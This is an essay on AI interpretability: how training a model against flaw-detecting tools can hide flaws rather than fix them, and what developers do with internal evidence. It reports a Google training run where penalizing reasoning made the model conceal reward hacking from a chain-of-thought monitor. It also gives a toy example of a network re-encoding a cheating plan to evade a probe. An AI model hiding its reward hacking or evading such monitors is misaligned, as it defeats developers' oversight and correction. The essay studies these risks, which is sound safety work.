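Training against the tool still helps in this example, because it reduces the share of flawed models from 20 per cent to 12 per cent. But it makes the tool useless afterwards, because every model now gets a clean result. The chance that a model with a clean result is flawed rises from 4.8 per cent to 12 per cent, so developers who kept using the old figure would underestimate the danger by more than half.

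If h is the share of visible flaws that training hides instead of repairing, the final share of flawed models is

0.04 + 0.16h

This falls below 4.8 per cent only if h is also below about 4.8 per cent. Developers who discard a flagged model and replace it with a new one that passes still have a 4.8 per cent chance of getting a flawed model, so repairing the old model is safer only if the repair fails less often than that.

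Discarding models has problems too. Training a large model is expensive, so a company may be reluctant to throw one away. A new model from the same data and methods may have the same flaw. If the developers keep adjusting their methods until a model passes, they are again selecting for flaws the tool can't detect, only more slowly.

Christiano advised developers to train failures away only if they had a great deal of faith in their methods. If they had doubts, he thought they should treat a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. A more modest precaution would be to keep at least one tool out of training and use it only to check the result. Even that tool would gradually become less useful if developers kept testing new versions with it until one passed.

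### A penalty on written reasoning

Google found a real example in 2026, although it involved a model's written reasoning and not its internal activity. Developers can read this reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this monitoring. It also warns that the monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and advises developers of advanced models to consider how their decisions affect it.

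Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

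During training, the model's solutions showed 26 per cent more signs of reward hacking, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. But terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who judged the run by these terms would have thought the penalty was working.

Google doesn't give the number of hacks in this passage. If that number rose by the same 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the beginning there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned would have caught 89 per cent of all hacks at the beginning and 64 per cent at the end.

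In a comparable run without a penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google concluded that the penalty, rather than something else, had made the model mention hacking less often. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

This is good evidence for the kind of failure Christiano feared, but it doesn't show that the same thing would happen with tools that read a model's internals. Training can remove words from a model's written reasoning without changing much else. But the model's internal activity produces its answer, so to hide a plan from a tool that reads this activity, training would have to change how the network represents the plan while keeping the plan effective.

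That might be harder, but it is possible in principle. Suppose a network has two internal numbers and represents a plan to cheat as (3, 0), and a probe measures the first number. Penalizing the probe's score could train the network to represent the plan as (0, 3) and its later layers to read the second number instead. The score would fall from 3 to 0, and the network would still cheat. A large network has thousands of such numbers, so it has many more ways to represent a plan where a probe won't detect it.

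Models can also differ in how well they control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, turned out to have more of this control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet.

### Noticing a problem or solving it

People disagreed in 2019 partly because they expected different things of interpretability. That October, Wei Dai complained in an Alignment Forum open thread that a wave of enthusiasm for transparency looked like "optimism by default + not thinking things through". Dai had been asking enthusiasts the same sceptical questions without getting good answers, and invited anyone to explain what was wrong with Dai's view.

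Shah thought interpretability probably wouldn't help if AI capabilities were going to jump suddenly, or if Dai wanted a proof that an AGI was safe. But if progress was gradual, Shah thought ordinary engineering practices should work, and the most obvious of these included interpretability and having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Shah suspected that Olah, Hubinger, Filan and Barnett would all defend their optimism on other grounds.

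Shah was confident in ordinary engineering because it usually works. It makes systems highly reliable but not perfectly so, and he accepted that this would be enough only if people could survive the first failure. This confidence was a large part of his general optimism about AI. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reports that, in a conversation with AI Impacts, he gave a 90 per cent chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. He gave this estimate largely because he expected gradual progress and thought researchers would correct problems as they arose.

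Dai offered social media as a counterexample. Many people think its recommendation algorithms damage public debate, but companies keep using them because they lack a technical solution and have competitors. Dai feared that increasingly capable AI systems would push civilization off course in the same way, while alignment work remained too slow or too expensive.

Shah replied that engineering practices let people notice a problem before it becomes catastrophic, but that getting everyone to stop is a problem of social coordination. He also wasn't sure that most people considered recommendation algorithms harmful overall, and if they did not, there was no agreement to act on. He accepted that interpretability wouldn't help in some of Dai's scenarios. For example, every AI system might honestly serve its users while competition forced those users to sacrifice everything except productivity. An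 auditor would find nothing wrong with any of the systems.

Dai then agreed that optimism about noticing problems made more sense. Dai's original complaint was about people who expected interpretability to solve alignment, for instance through human feedback on a network's decompiled code. Dai still supported the research because every other approach also seemed unlikely to work, and a combination might succeed.

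Shah and Dai were judging interpretability for different purposes, which explains much of the wider dispute. Shah defended it as a way to notice problems in a world that would have time to respond, while Dai attacked it as a way to build aligned systems. Both could be right, and the evidence on training models against interpretability tools fits both positions. A tool that finds flaws well can become much less useful when developers also use it to remove them.

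Barnett at first defended the tools in the same discussion. He argued that if an explanation of a network was wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the network would probably be doing something harmless in most of those cases. Engineers don't use quantum mechanics to design bridges, he said, because a bridge doesn't exploit the small errors in simpler theories. A day later he published the argument that a deceptive model could exploit such errors. When someone asked about the apparent contradiction, he answered that the tools were useful in the ordinary case but could fail in the deceptive one.

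### What developers do with what they find

Developers now look inside some of their most advanced models before releasing them, so we can ask whether this has changed what they do. Anthropic has the most ambitious plans. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei set the company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. He imagined a cycle like medical imaging, in which a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a treatment and scans again to see whether it worked.

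The comparison with medical scanning works better for finding problems than for fixing them. A drug that shrinks a tumour doesn't also make it invisible to the scanner, but training could make a model's problems invisible to interpretability tools, particularly if developers chose each treatment by how clean it made the next scan. Amodei's cycle is much safer if the treatment doesn't depend on the scanner.

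The essay also called for more people to work on interpretability. *Dario Amodei — The Urgency of Interpretability*, a set of reading notes on the essay, says he wants researchers to put more effort into the field, which gets far less attention than new models do. He thinks neuroscientists in particular should consider switching to it, because artificial networks are often easier to study than brains. He also wants governments to encourage companies to be transparent without regulating them heavily. This would give society more chances to notice problems, but people would still have to act on what they learned.

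Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released with the model in September 2025, shows how internal evidence can help with an assessment. When researchers suppressed internal representations that seemed to correspond to the model's awareness of being tested, the model behaved badly somewhat more often in some tests. That result would have been hard to get from behavioural testing alone, and it helped Anthropic judge how far to trust its other tests.

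Evidence from inside a model may have been useful even if the company released the model, since it might have been reassuring enough to justify the release. But it is hard to find a public case in which a company held back a model because of something researchers saw in its activations. That may be because no model so far has had a serious enough flaw that only internal tools could reveal, or because companies don't yet trust the tools enough to overrule good results on other tests. There may also be cases that outsiders don't know about, since companies rarely explain in much detail why they didn't release a model.

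Formal rules for releasing models have depended more on what the models can do. In October 2025, five months after releasing Claude Opus 4 to the public, Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot report on the risk that the model would cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes. The company wanted to practise making the kind of argument it expected to need for more capable models, and it had METR, an independent evaluation organization, review the report. Anthropic described the report as "not currently load-bearing" under its safety policy, because Opus 4 had not reached the policy's threshold for the ability to do AI research.
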